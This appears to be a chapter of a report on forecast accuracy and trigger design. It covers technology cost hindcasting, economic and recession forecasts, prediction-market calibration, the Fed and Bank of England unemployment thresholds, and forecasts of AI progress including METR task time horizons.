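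They used a method called hindcasting. For every possible starting year in the past, they took only the yearly changes in cost just before it, extended the average change forward, and compared the result with what happened. The main test used five yearly changes each time and produced 6,391 forecasts at horizons of 1 to 20 years.

The sample involves some hindsight, because Farmer and Lafond needed the full record to choose the 53 improving technologies, and a forecaster at the time would not have had it. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among the 13 they dropped. They report that their basic results do not depend on which series they include, but the test is still better evidence of how fast improving technologies improve than of which technologies will improve.

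### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond start from a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. They work with the natural logarithm of cost, because this turns percentage changes into steps that add up. A step of −0.10 is a fall of about 10%. Each year's step is the trend plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + trend + shock

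The shocks have a standard deviation of K, the yearly volatility. They are permanent, so a year of unusually high costs raises the starting point for every later year. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend as the average change over the last *m* years and extends it *t* years ahead. There are two ways for her to be wrong. New shocks will arrive, and her estimate of the trend may be off, in which case she repeats the mistake every year:

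forecast error = sum of the next *t* shocks + *t* × (true trend − estimated trend)

Each shock has variance K², so *t* independent shocks have a combined variance of K²*t*. The estimated trend is an average of *m* yearly changes, so its variance is K²/*m*. Multiplying it by *t* multiplies the variance by *t*², which gives K²*t*²/*m*. Past shocks caused the error in the trend and future shocks are independent of them, so the two variances add:

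error variance = K²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate a trend of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. The table applies the formula to a technology with those values, a cost of 100 today and ten years of past data. The typical error is one standard deviation, so the true cost should fall within the range about two-thirds of the time.

| Horizon *t* | *t* (shocks) | *t*²/*m* (misjudged trend) | Typical error | Central forecast and range | Chance that cost exceeds today's |
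|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.1 | factor of 1.17 | 90 (77 to 106) | 26% |
| 5 years | 5 | 2.5 | factor of 1.5 | 61 (40 to 91) | 11% |
| 10 years | 10 | 10 | factor of 2.0 | 37 (19 to 72) | 7% |
| 20 years | 20 | 40 | factor of 3.2 | 14 (4 to 43) | 4% |

At short horizons, most of the error comes from shocks. Error in the estimated trend contributes as much as shocks do when the horizon equals the length of the record, here ten years, and accounts for two-thirds of the variance at twenty years. A longer record reduces the trend error but not the shocks. With 33 years of data, the typical twenty-year error would be a factor of 2.3, and with unlimited data it would still be 2.0.

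The last column moves in the opposite direction from the error. As the horizon grows, the forecaster becomes less certain what the cost will be but more confident that it will be lower than today, because the expected fall grows faster than the uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules, made from 33 years of data, gave roughly a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level. A government planning electricity grids could have relied on the direction of that forecast while treating any particular price as a guess.

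### How well the formula fits

The hindcast errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but they were larger, partly because the forecaster must estimate K from the same few years. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 1.29 for a ten-year record and 2 for the five-year records in their main test. Even after this correction, the observed squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute the remaining gap to shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next instead of being independent. In the example above, doubling the variance raises the typical error from a factor of 2.0 to 2.6 at ten years and from 3.2 to 5.2 at twenty.

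At horizons beyond about eleven years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, although few series were long enough to test this. Several trends in the data broke, and the hindcast errors reflect this, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that the breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

Volatility, K, was higher for technologies that improved faster. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. A technology whose cost falls by about 40% a year (a fall of 0.5 in log cost) would have a K of 0.4. With a ten-year record, a forecast of its cost five years ahead would typically be off by a factor of 3.0.

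For a date trigger, however, the error that matters is in the forecast date, which is roughly the error in log cost divided by the yearly trend. Suppose the solar trend reaches some price threshold in ten years. The typical error in log cost at that distance is 0.67 and log cost falls by 0.10 a year, so the crossing could easily come nearly seven years early or late. In the same dataset, the log cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year, with a volatility of 0.24. Their typical ten-year error is a factor of 2.9, which is worse than for solar modules but equals only about two years of progress. Fast trends can therefore give poor forecasts of the level but fairly good forecasts of the date, provided the trend continues. That condition matters a great deal for extrapolations of AI task time horizons, which rest on only a few years of data.

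A series also may not measure the same thing throughout. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is a stable unit, but television sets became much better over the course of Farmer and Lafond's series, so their prices understate the progress.

### Experts and models on energy costs

Forecasts that use more information are not necessarily better than a simple trend over time. Wright's law, a popular alternative, links cost to cumulative production instead of time, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods by hindcasting and found that Wright's law did only slightly better. In the vast majority of cases, both methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. In real forecasts, Wright's law also requires a prediction of future production, which adds another source of error.

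There is only weak evidence that experts forecast energy technologies better than a simple extension of the trend, although they may know about a new factory or a coming shortage before it shows up in the data. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. In their own dataset, nuclear costs rose by about 0.13 a year in log terms, so anyone extending the trend, once it had begun, would have expected further increases. They warn that experts may share the same information, follow one another or have an interest in the answer.

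For solar power, they compared their forecast with two earlier surveys of experts. In the survey by Bosetti and colleagues, individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity look narrow compared with the model's range, even though the model covered only the modules. In the survey by Curtright and colleagues, the experts' probabilities that modules would cost less than $0.30 a watt in 2030 were broadly similar to the model's. These comparisons are evidence of how confident the experts were, but not of whether they or the model were more accurate. If narrow ranges like those in the Bosetti survey are typical, a forecast trigger based on expert probabilities would assign costs outside those ranges a lower probability than past errors suggest.

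Farmer and Lafond recommend using experts and models side by side, but how to combine them is less obvious. Mullins cites work by Carbone and colleagues in which quantitative forecasts became less accurate after experts revised them. Keeping expert and model forecasts separate, and investigating any large gap between them, would avoid that problem.

### From a trend to a use or a harm

Policymakers usually care about an event, such as the first widespread use of a technology or the first serious accident, and a cost trend is only indirect evidence about it. The simplest case is a technology that people will adopt once it is cheaper than a rival. Farmer and Lafond show how to calculate the probability that the technology will have become cheaper by a given date, which requires adding the uncertainties about both costs.

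Suppose a new technology costs twice as much as an old one today. The new one's cost has been falling by about 10% a year, while the old one's has no trend. Both costs have a volatility of 0.15 and a ten-year record. The central forecasts cross after about seven years. But by the simple formula, the new technology already has a 17% chance of being cheaper after three years, and still has only a 63% chance after ten years and a 79% chance after twenty. A regulator who set a date trigger for year seven would be making a reasonable central guess, but with a substantial chance of being many years early or late.

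Most events are harder to forecast than this because they depend on more than price. In 1956, a watt of solar capacity cost about 2,330 times as much as it would in 2013, after adjusting for inflation. Two years later, solar cells were powering the satellite Vanguard I, whose designers had few other ways to supply electricity in orbit. Calculating when solar power would become cheaper than coal would not have predicted that date. Kahn and Wiener's forecast that nuclear explosives would be used for mining was wrong in the other direction. The devices existed in 1967, but the civilian use never became established.

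Harms are even harder to predict from a trend, because they also depend on who obtains the technology, what they want to do with it and what protections are in place. Training compute, for example, is an input to AI, and its growth alone does not show when someone will use a model to cause serious damage. A threshold on a cost or performance curve is useful as a state trigger only if separate evidence links that level to the harm. The threshold also needs a safety margin to allow for harmful uses that arrive while the technology is still expensive or unreliable.

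## Economic forecasts and the central banks that tied interest rates to unemployment

Economic forecasters have a fuller track record than technology forecasters, because they predict the same few quantities every month or quarter and their predictions can soon be checked against official statistics. That record shows that forecasts of quarterly growth are useful only up to about half a year ahead. Central banks still have to plan several years ahead, and in 2012 and 2013 two of them tried to do so by tying interest rates to unemployment.

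### How far ahead forecasts beat the average

In economics, the historical average plays the part of the base rate. Someone who knows only that an economy has grown by 0.5% a quarter can predict 0.5% for every future quarter. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, measure how much a forecast improves on this:

forecast content = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast ÷ mean squared error of the average)

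A perfect forecast has a content of 1, and a forecast no better than the average has a content of 0. Galbraith's *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series* defines the content horizon as the distance beyond which forecasts add nothing to the average.

A forecast's content falls more slowly with distance when departures from the average last longer. Suppose a fraction α of this quarter's departure carries over into the next quarter, and random shocks make up the rest of the next quarter's departure. After *h* quarters, α^*h* of today's departure remains. The best forecast is the average plus that remainder, and its content is α^(2*h*).

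| Quarters ahead | Content if α = 0.3 | Content if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 81% |
| 2 | 1% | 66% |
| 4 | 0% | 43% |
| 8 | 0% | 19% |
| 12 | 0% | 8% |

These figures apply to a forecaster who knows α. In practice she has to estimate it, and at long distances the error in her estimate can make her forecast worse than the plain average.

Galbraith and Tkacz estimated content horizons from American and Canadian data for 1969 to 2004, using methods that ranged from simple extrapolation to models that condensed as many as 229 data series. For quarterly growth in gross domestic product (GDP), even the best method's content fell below 5% after one quarter in both countries. They also reviewed about eighty published forecasting studies. The typical study of American GDP forecast eight quarters ahead, and the longest forecast forty. Meteorologists, by contrast, seldom publish daily temperature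 forecasts more than seven days ahead.

Professional forecasters, who can use judgement as well as models, do only slightly better. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) developed statistical tests of how far ahead forecasts stay informative. They applied them to the average forecasts that Consensus Economics collects for the G7 countries and the euro area, mostly from 1996 to 2016. The tests work outwards from the current quarter until the forecasts no longer reliably beat the average of the variable being forecast. For quarterly GDP growth, the median country's forecasts were informative for about two quarters. On the more dependable of the two tests, the figure ranged from one quarter in Japan and Canada to five in Italy. For inflation over the previous year, the median was three quarters.

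Galbraith and Tkacz had found that inflation forecasts were still informative 36 months ahead, the longest distance they tested. Their benchmark, average inflation over the whole period, probably explains much of the gap. It was easy to beat because their data include the high inflation of the 1970s and the low inflation of the 1990s. They warn that a shift in the average may have exaggerated their inflation horizons.

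The definition of a growth rate also affects how far ahead a forecast seems informative, as Breitung and Knüppel (2018) explain in *The trouble with predictions*. A year-on-year inflation rate is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates. For the year ending two quarters from now, one quarter is already over, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the future can still do better than predicting the average. All four quarters are unknown only at three quarters ahead. An inflation forecast that stays informative for three quarters may therefore reflect knowledge of only the current quarter.

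Euro-area central banks still publish projections three years ahead. Breitung and Knüppel suggest treating the later years as scenarios that show how the economy might respond to an assumed path of interest rates. They also acknowledge that their sample may be too small to detect a little information in longer-range forecasts.

### Recessions

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how forecasts perform in the years when a warning would be most useful. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Annual output fell in 153 of 1,306 cases, a base rate of 12%. In the table, a recession counts as predicted if the average private-sector forecast was for output to fall.

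| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Share of alarms that proved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was 5.85 percentage points too high. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better than the private sector, predicting six of the 153 recessions at that stage. BNN Bloomberg (2019) quotes the economist Brigden, who found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

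The early forecasts had some value. When forecasters predicted in April that output would fall the following year, they were right 38% of the time, about three times the base rate. But waiting for a central forecast of falling output sets a very high threshold for action. A country with a 30% chance of recession will normally still have a positive growth forecast, and under the cost-loss rule a 30% chance can easily justify precautions.

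Forecasters also became more pessimistic before they predicted a fall in output. In 134 of the 153 cases, they lowered their growth forecasts between April and October of the year before the recession. A trigger based on the size of that cut would have caught more recessions than one that required a forecast of negative growth. It would also have raised more false alarms, because forecasters tend to lower their growth forecasts in ordinary years too.

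An and colleagues consider whether forecasters miss recessions because they lack information or because they fear the embarrassment of a wrong call. Forecasters also miss booms, and even in December of a boom year the average forecast was about 1.5 points too low. Fear of raising a false alarm would not obviously explain that, so they lean towards a lack of information but leave the question open.

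### Prediction markets and time to expiry

Prediction market prices become harder to interpret when the event is far off, partly because of how the contracts work. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, studied 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened about 15% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened about 87% of the time. Prices were too close to 50 cents, and more so when over 100 days remained.

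Page and Clemen explain this by the cost of tying up money. Suppose a contract costs 80 cents and pays a dollar in a year if the event happens. A trader who wants a 10% return will buy only if she thinks the probability is above 88%. A trader who wants the same return from betting against the event stakes only 20 cents, so he will bet if he thinks the probability is below 78%. Buyers must therefore think the price is at least eight points too low, while sellers need only think it is two points too high. This difference pulls high prices down, and the same effect in reverse pushes low prices up.

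The effect compounds, so a trader who requires the same 10% a year would pay no more than 62 cents for a five-year contract, even if certain of the event. A trigger set at a 70% forecast would not fire at that distance. Real markets are less extreme, since Page and Clemen found people trading long-dated contracts at prices their model rules out. Paying interest on traders' deposits should reduce the bias, but Intrade paid it only on balances above $20,000, and the bias remained.

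Kalshi's prices had the same bias at long distances, but its size varied by subject. By Le's estimates, a contract trading at 70 cents corresponded to the following probabilities:

| Subject | Within an hour of the outcome | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 69% |

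Traders lose the same interest on money tied up for a month whatever the subject, so lost interest cannot explain why politics and entertainment differ so much. Le suggests that bets by committed partisans on both sides of a political question cancel out and leave the price near the middle.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) also found that Kalshi's prices became more accurate as markets approached closing, and they found a similar bias in favour of unlikely outcomes.

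### Share prices over ten years

Share returns are a disputed exception to the rule that economic forecasts get worse with distance. In work published from 1988 onwards, the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller argued that share valuations do little to help predict returns over the next year but help a good deal over the next ten. They compared share prices with average company earnings over the previous decade. When prices are high by that measure, later returns have tended to be low.

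An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose high valuations lower the expected return by 2 percentage points a year, and yearly returns vary randomly with a standard deviation of 18 points. Valuation then accounts for about 1% of the variation in one-year returns. Over ten years, the valuation effect adds up to 20 points, but the standard deviation of the random variation grows only to about 57 points because independent yearly shocks partly cancel. Valuation therefore accounts for 11% of the variation in ten-year returns. The direction of change in Farmer and Lafond's solar forecasts became more certain for the same reason.

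There is less evidence for the real effect than there appears to be. A century of data contains only ten separate decades, and the ten-year returns that begin in 1950 and 1951 share nine years. In the best-known reply, published in 2008, Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested whether an investor using only the data available at the time would have forecast returns better than the historical average did, the same benchmark that content horizons use. Most of the published predictors, including valuation ratios, failed this test. Welch, Goyal and a colleague later repeated it with data up to 2021 and 29 newer predictors. More than a third of these no longer worked even in the data used to fit them, though a few held up reasonably well.

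Even if Campbell and Shiller are right, their forecast would make a poor date trigger because it concerns the average return over a decade and does not indicate which year prices will fall.

### The Federal Reserve replaces a date with a threshold

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had held its short-term interest rate near zero since December 2008. It could hardly cut further, but it could still lower long-term borrowing costs by persuading people that the rate would stay low for years. At first it did so by giving dates, and in December 2011 it expected to keep the rate exceptionally low "at least through mid-2013" (Federal Reserve, 2011). A year later the date had moved to the middle of 2015, according to Treasury & Risk's *Bernanke wields new tools* (2012).

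If a central bank postpones the date it has given for raising interest rates, the public cannot tell whether officials have become more willing to stimulate the economy or more pessimistic about it. The economist Bernard Baumohl also criticized the Fed's date, telling the Los Angeles Times (*Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*) that it was "self-defeating" because it gave employers no reason to spend soon.

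On 12 December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) dropped the date. It now expected to keep the rate near zero at least as long as all of the following held:

- unemployment was above 6.5%;
- its projection for inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%;
- the public's long-term inflation expectations remained stable.

*Fed to Hold Rates Down Until Jobless Rate Is Below 6.5%* (2012) reports that unemployment had been 7.7% the month before the announcement. If the recovery disappoints, unemployment falls more slowly and the threshold automatically keeps the interest rate low for longer. With a fixed date, the Fed would need a new announcement to extend the low rate.

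The Fed still used forecasts alongside the thresholds. It described the thresholds as consistent with its earlier date, which implies that it expected unemployment to reach 6.5% around the middle of 2015. In projections published with the decision, 13 of the Fed's 19 policymakers expected the first rate rise in 2015.

The inflation condition was itself a forecast trigger, based on projections four to eight quarters ahead. Breitung and Knüppel's evidence suggests that inflation forecasts have little predictive content at that distance. If inflation usually runs near 2%, such a projection would rarely exceed 2.5%, regardless of where inflation was heading. The condition may have reassured people who worried about inflation, but it was a poor way to detect rising inflation in advance.

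In the *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* for March 2013, Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, called the rule's conditions "thresholds, not triggers", because crossing one would not automatically lead to a rate rise. He was using "trigger" in a narrower sense than is usual in policy design. In the usual sense, the Fed had set up a state trigger whose response was to reconsider the rate. It had said what it expected to do before a crossing and left itself free to decide what to do afterwards.

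Unemployment then fell much faster than the Fed had expected. In December 2013, with unemployment at about 7%, the Fed loosened its guidance further, saying that interest rates would probably stay near zero "well past the time" that unemployment dropped below 6.5% (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference*, 2013). In March 2014 it removed the number and said it would look at a wide range of information on jobs, inflation and financial conditions. Unemployment fell below 6.5% the following month. The first rate rise came in December 2015.

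### The Bank of England's 7%

The Bank of England adopted a similar rule in August 2013, when British unemployment was 7.8%. It said it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Three "knockouts" could end the commitment early. Two concerned inflation, and the third would apply if the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates seriously threatened the financial system.

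In its *Inflation Report* that month, the Bank expected unemployment to take about three years to reach 7%. By November it expected this to happen at least a year sooner. In January 2014 official statistics showed unemployment at 7.1%, and in February the Bank replaced the threshold. Figures published in April showed that unemployment had averaged 6.9% over the three months to February.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
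|---|---|---|
| Threshold adopted | December 2012 | August 2013 |
| Unemployment at the time | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| When the bank expected to reach it | About mid-2015 | About mid-2016 |
| Guidance replaced | March 2014 | February 2014 |
| First reading below the threshold | April 2014 | Three months to February 2014 |
| First rate rise | December 2015 | November 2017 |
| Unemployment at the first rise | 5.0% | 4.3% |

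Both banks withdrew their thresholds shortly before official figures showed that unemployment had crossed them. Britain's next interest rate change was a cut, in August 2016.

The Bank had expected productivity to recover along with the economy, so that firms would meet much of the extra demand with their existing workers and unemployment would fall slowly. Output grew faster than the Bank expected, but productivity barely improved, so firms hired instead. In its *Inflation Report* of February 2014, the Bank estimated that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of GDP, partly because many people in work wanted more hours. Inflation was close to its 2% target. The Bank therefore saw room for further recovery before it needed to raise rates, and its new guidance referred to spare capacity in general.

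### A wrong forecast and a changed indicator

The British forecast of when unemployment would reach 7% was wrong by about two years. A promise to hold rates until mid-2016 would have committed the Bank whatever happened to jobs or prices. Because the Bank used an unemployment threshold instead, policymakers reconsidered rates within six months, when the labour market had changed. A state trigger can therefore work even when the forecast of its timing is wrong.

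Dates did better than the unemployment threshold in some respects. The Fed's abandoned date of mid-2015 was only about six months before its first rate rise, while unemployment crossed the threshold 20 months before. In 2012, most Fed policymakers also picked the right year for the first rise. However, they were partly forecasting their own decisions, which is easier than forecasting the economy. The date that the Fed had given in 2011 was much less accurate and would have expired two and a half years before the first rise.

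The more serious failure was in the indicator. When setting interest rates, both banks used unemployment to measure how much further the economy could grow before inflation picked up, not as a goal in itself. The relationship between unemployment and that room for growth changed.

The US unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, which was part of the trouble. If 100 people have or want jobs and eight of them are unemployed, the rate is 8%. If two of the eight give up looking, it drops to 6.1% although nobody has found a job. Something like this happened in 2013, when American unemployment fell by more than a percentage point while the share of adults in work hardly moved. Some of those who left the labour force were retiring, so economists disagreed about how much slack remained.

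In Britain, weak productivity brought unemployment down earlier than forecast and also meant that 7% unemployment no longer indicated what the Bank had thought it would. When an indicator reaches its threshold years early, policymakers therefore have reason to check what it is measuring. Training compute, which AI laws use as a sign of what a model can do, can similarly lose its meaning as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

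The extra conditions only partly protected the banks. The inflation tests and knockouts covered the possibility that low rates would become dangerous before unemployment reached the threshold, but not the possibility that unemployment would reach it too soon. The banks avoided raising rates prematurely because crossing the threshold committed them only to reconsider rates.

Because of that flexibility, companies and households that expected rates to rise once unemployment reached 6.5% or 7% had misunderstood the rule, and even those that understood it knew little about what would happen afterwards. The banks could also take their time reconsidering, because inflation was low and keeping rates near zero for a few more months did little harm. When a threshold marks a possible danger, the same design needs a rule for what happens during the review, such as keeping precautions in place until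 it is finished.

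## Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

When the Bank of England misjudged unemployment, it could still check the actual figure every month. AI forecasters have less information. Their dates for human-level AI can move by more than a decade from one survey to the next, and researchers keep having to replace the tests that measure how capable models are. Where outcomes are now known, progress was mostly faster than forecasters expected.

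### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers. They ask respondents when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was about 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, which took place after the release of ChatGPT.

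Respondents to the same surveys also forecast the date of "full automation of labour", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. That date moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey, which is still 69 years after the date for machine intelligence. The gap makes little sense, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), attributes the later date to the fact that full automation also requires economic deployment. But both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The questions that came just before the one on full automation are a likelier cause. They asked respondents to estimate when particular jobs, such as surgeon, would be automated, and to name an occupation they expected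 to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest cases first probably led respondents to give later dates for full automation. Grace and colleagues do not claim to know the reason.

Some respondents name the year by which an event has a 50% chance, while others give its probability by a set year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such differences in framing can also shift the date by 10 to 15 years, as much as the change from 2022 to 2023. A legislature that wanted a rule to start when researchers expect human-level AI could therefore use the same survey to justify 2047 or 2116. Both dates moved earlier, so the direction of the change is more dependable than the dates themselves.

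The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, contains more recent panel forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

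Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 40% than 50%. If AGI does arrive this century, experts gave a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. A policy triggered by a date would have to pick one year from that 26-year range.

### Resolved questions

Forecasters badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics even one year ahead. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of what the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, would be in June 2022. The median forecast was 12.7%, but Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the actual score was 50.3%.

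The Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions over three years in its existential-risk tournament, which brought together superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate in 2022. Most of the questions concerned long-term dangers, but some had answers by mid-2025, and the institute scored these in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The table gives the probability each group had assigned to AI progress as fast as what occurred.

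| Result reached by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These figures, scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, give superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and experts 0.58, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% (lower is better). The comparison is harsh because it includes only things that happened. One surge in language models also lay behind all four, so the result is closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. But one such miss is enough to make a forecast trigger fail. A government that planned to act once either group gave a 10% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 would never have acted.

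The same participants expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so general caution about technology does not explain the miss. Superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group across all the resolved questions.

AI systems have also become good forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The questions ran from May to August 2026, so they tested forecasts over weeks or a few months. That covers the one-month and three-month horizons in Abaluck's proposal for automated forecasts of AI disasters, but it provides no evidence about his six-month and twelve-month horizons or about forecasts for the 2040s.

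### Benchmark scores at launch and in November 2026

Many surprises have come from tests designed to resist AI for years.

| Benchmark | Best score at or near launch | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% on the standard setup |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |

ARC-AGI-3 puts players in unfamiliar environments whose rules they must work out themselves. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans could solve all of the environments. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in his *Astra 6.2's Brain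 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such a large difference between models makes it hard to extrapolate the index smoothly. The Humanity's Last Exam score comes from the same announcement.

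It is hard to tell from a score near zero how far away success is. Suppose a test has 100 problems of roughly similar difficulty. A model slightly too weak for them and one far too weak both score close to 0. Once models reach the level of the problems, the score climbs quickly. If a regulator in March 2026 had promised new safeguards when a model passed 50% on ARC-AGI-3, and these took a year to build, the trigger would have fired at least four months before the safeguards could be ready.

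### The growth of task time horizons

Because single tests quickly become too easy for new models, many forecasters use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. An agent's task time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

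In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure for METR and put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

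Progress had not slowed by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have given six hours by then, and 27 hours only in early 2028. The older trend was therefore about 15 months late on a forecast less than two years ahead, although the comparison is approximate because the tasks changed.

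Experts also underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel predicted the longest task that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert expected models to complete eight-hour tasks at that reliability by 2030. Even if the record doubled only every seven months after the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

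Forecasters who correct for such errors can overshoot. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast, though the newer tasks may be harder. The episode shows the risk of revising a yearly forecast after one surprising measurement.

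### Extrapolating to a month and a year of work

To extend the trend, divide the target task length by the current horizon, count the doublings needed, and multiply by the doubling time:

months to target = log₂(target ÷ current horizon) × doubling time

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year about 2,000. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026:

| Task length | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling | Gap between dates |
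|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 2.6 | 9 months (about September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) | 9 months |
| 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22 months (late 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) | 21 months |

Each doubling adds 3.4 months to the gap between the dates implied by the two rates. An error in the starting point shifts the date by the same amount however distant the target is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast rate, whether the target is a month of work or a year. ErnestScribbler's estimates of the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but this tests how well METR measured past growth, not whether growth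 will continue at the same rate.

Policymakers can use the first row of the table more easily than the second. If a safeguard against models that can do a month's work takes a year to build, it is already late on the fast trend, while the slow trend leaves six months to spare. Starting immediately would mean preparing at most six months early. For year-long tasks, a government could wait ten months on the fast trend and 31 on the slow one, and new measurements would arrive in the meantime. AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time below the fast trend's, and shortages of computing power or data could lengthen it beyond the slow trend's.

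### Ability is getting harder to measure

METR warns in the full title of its November post that AI capabilities are "getting harder to measure". By May 2026, it was already labelling estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its task set at the time. Long tasks are expensive to time because it means paying professionals for days of work. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

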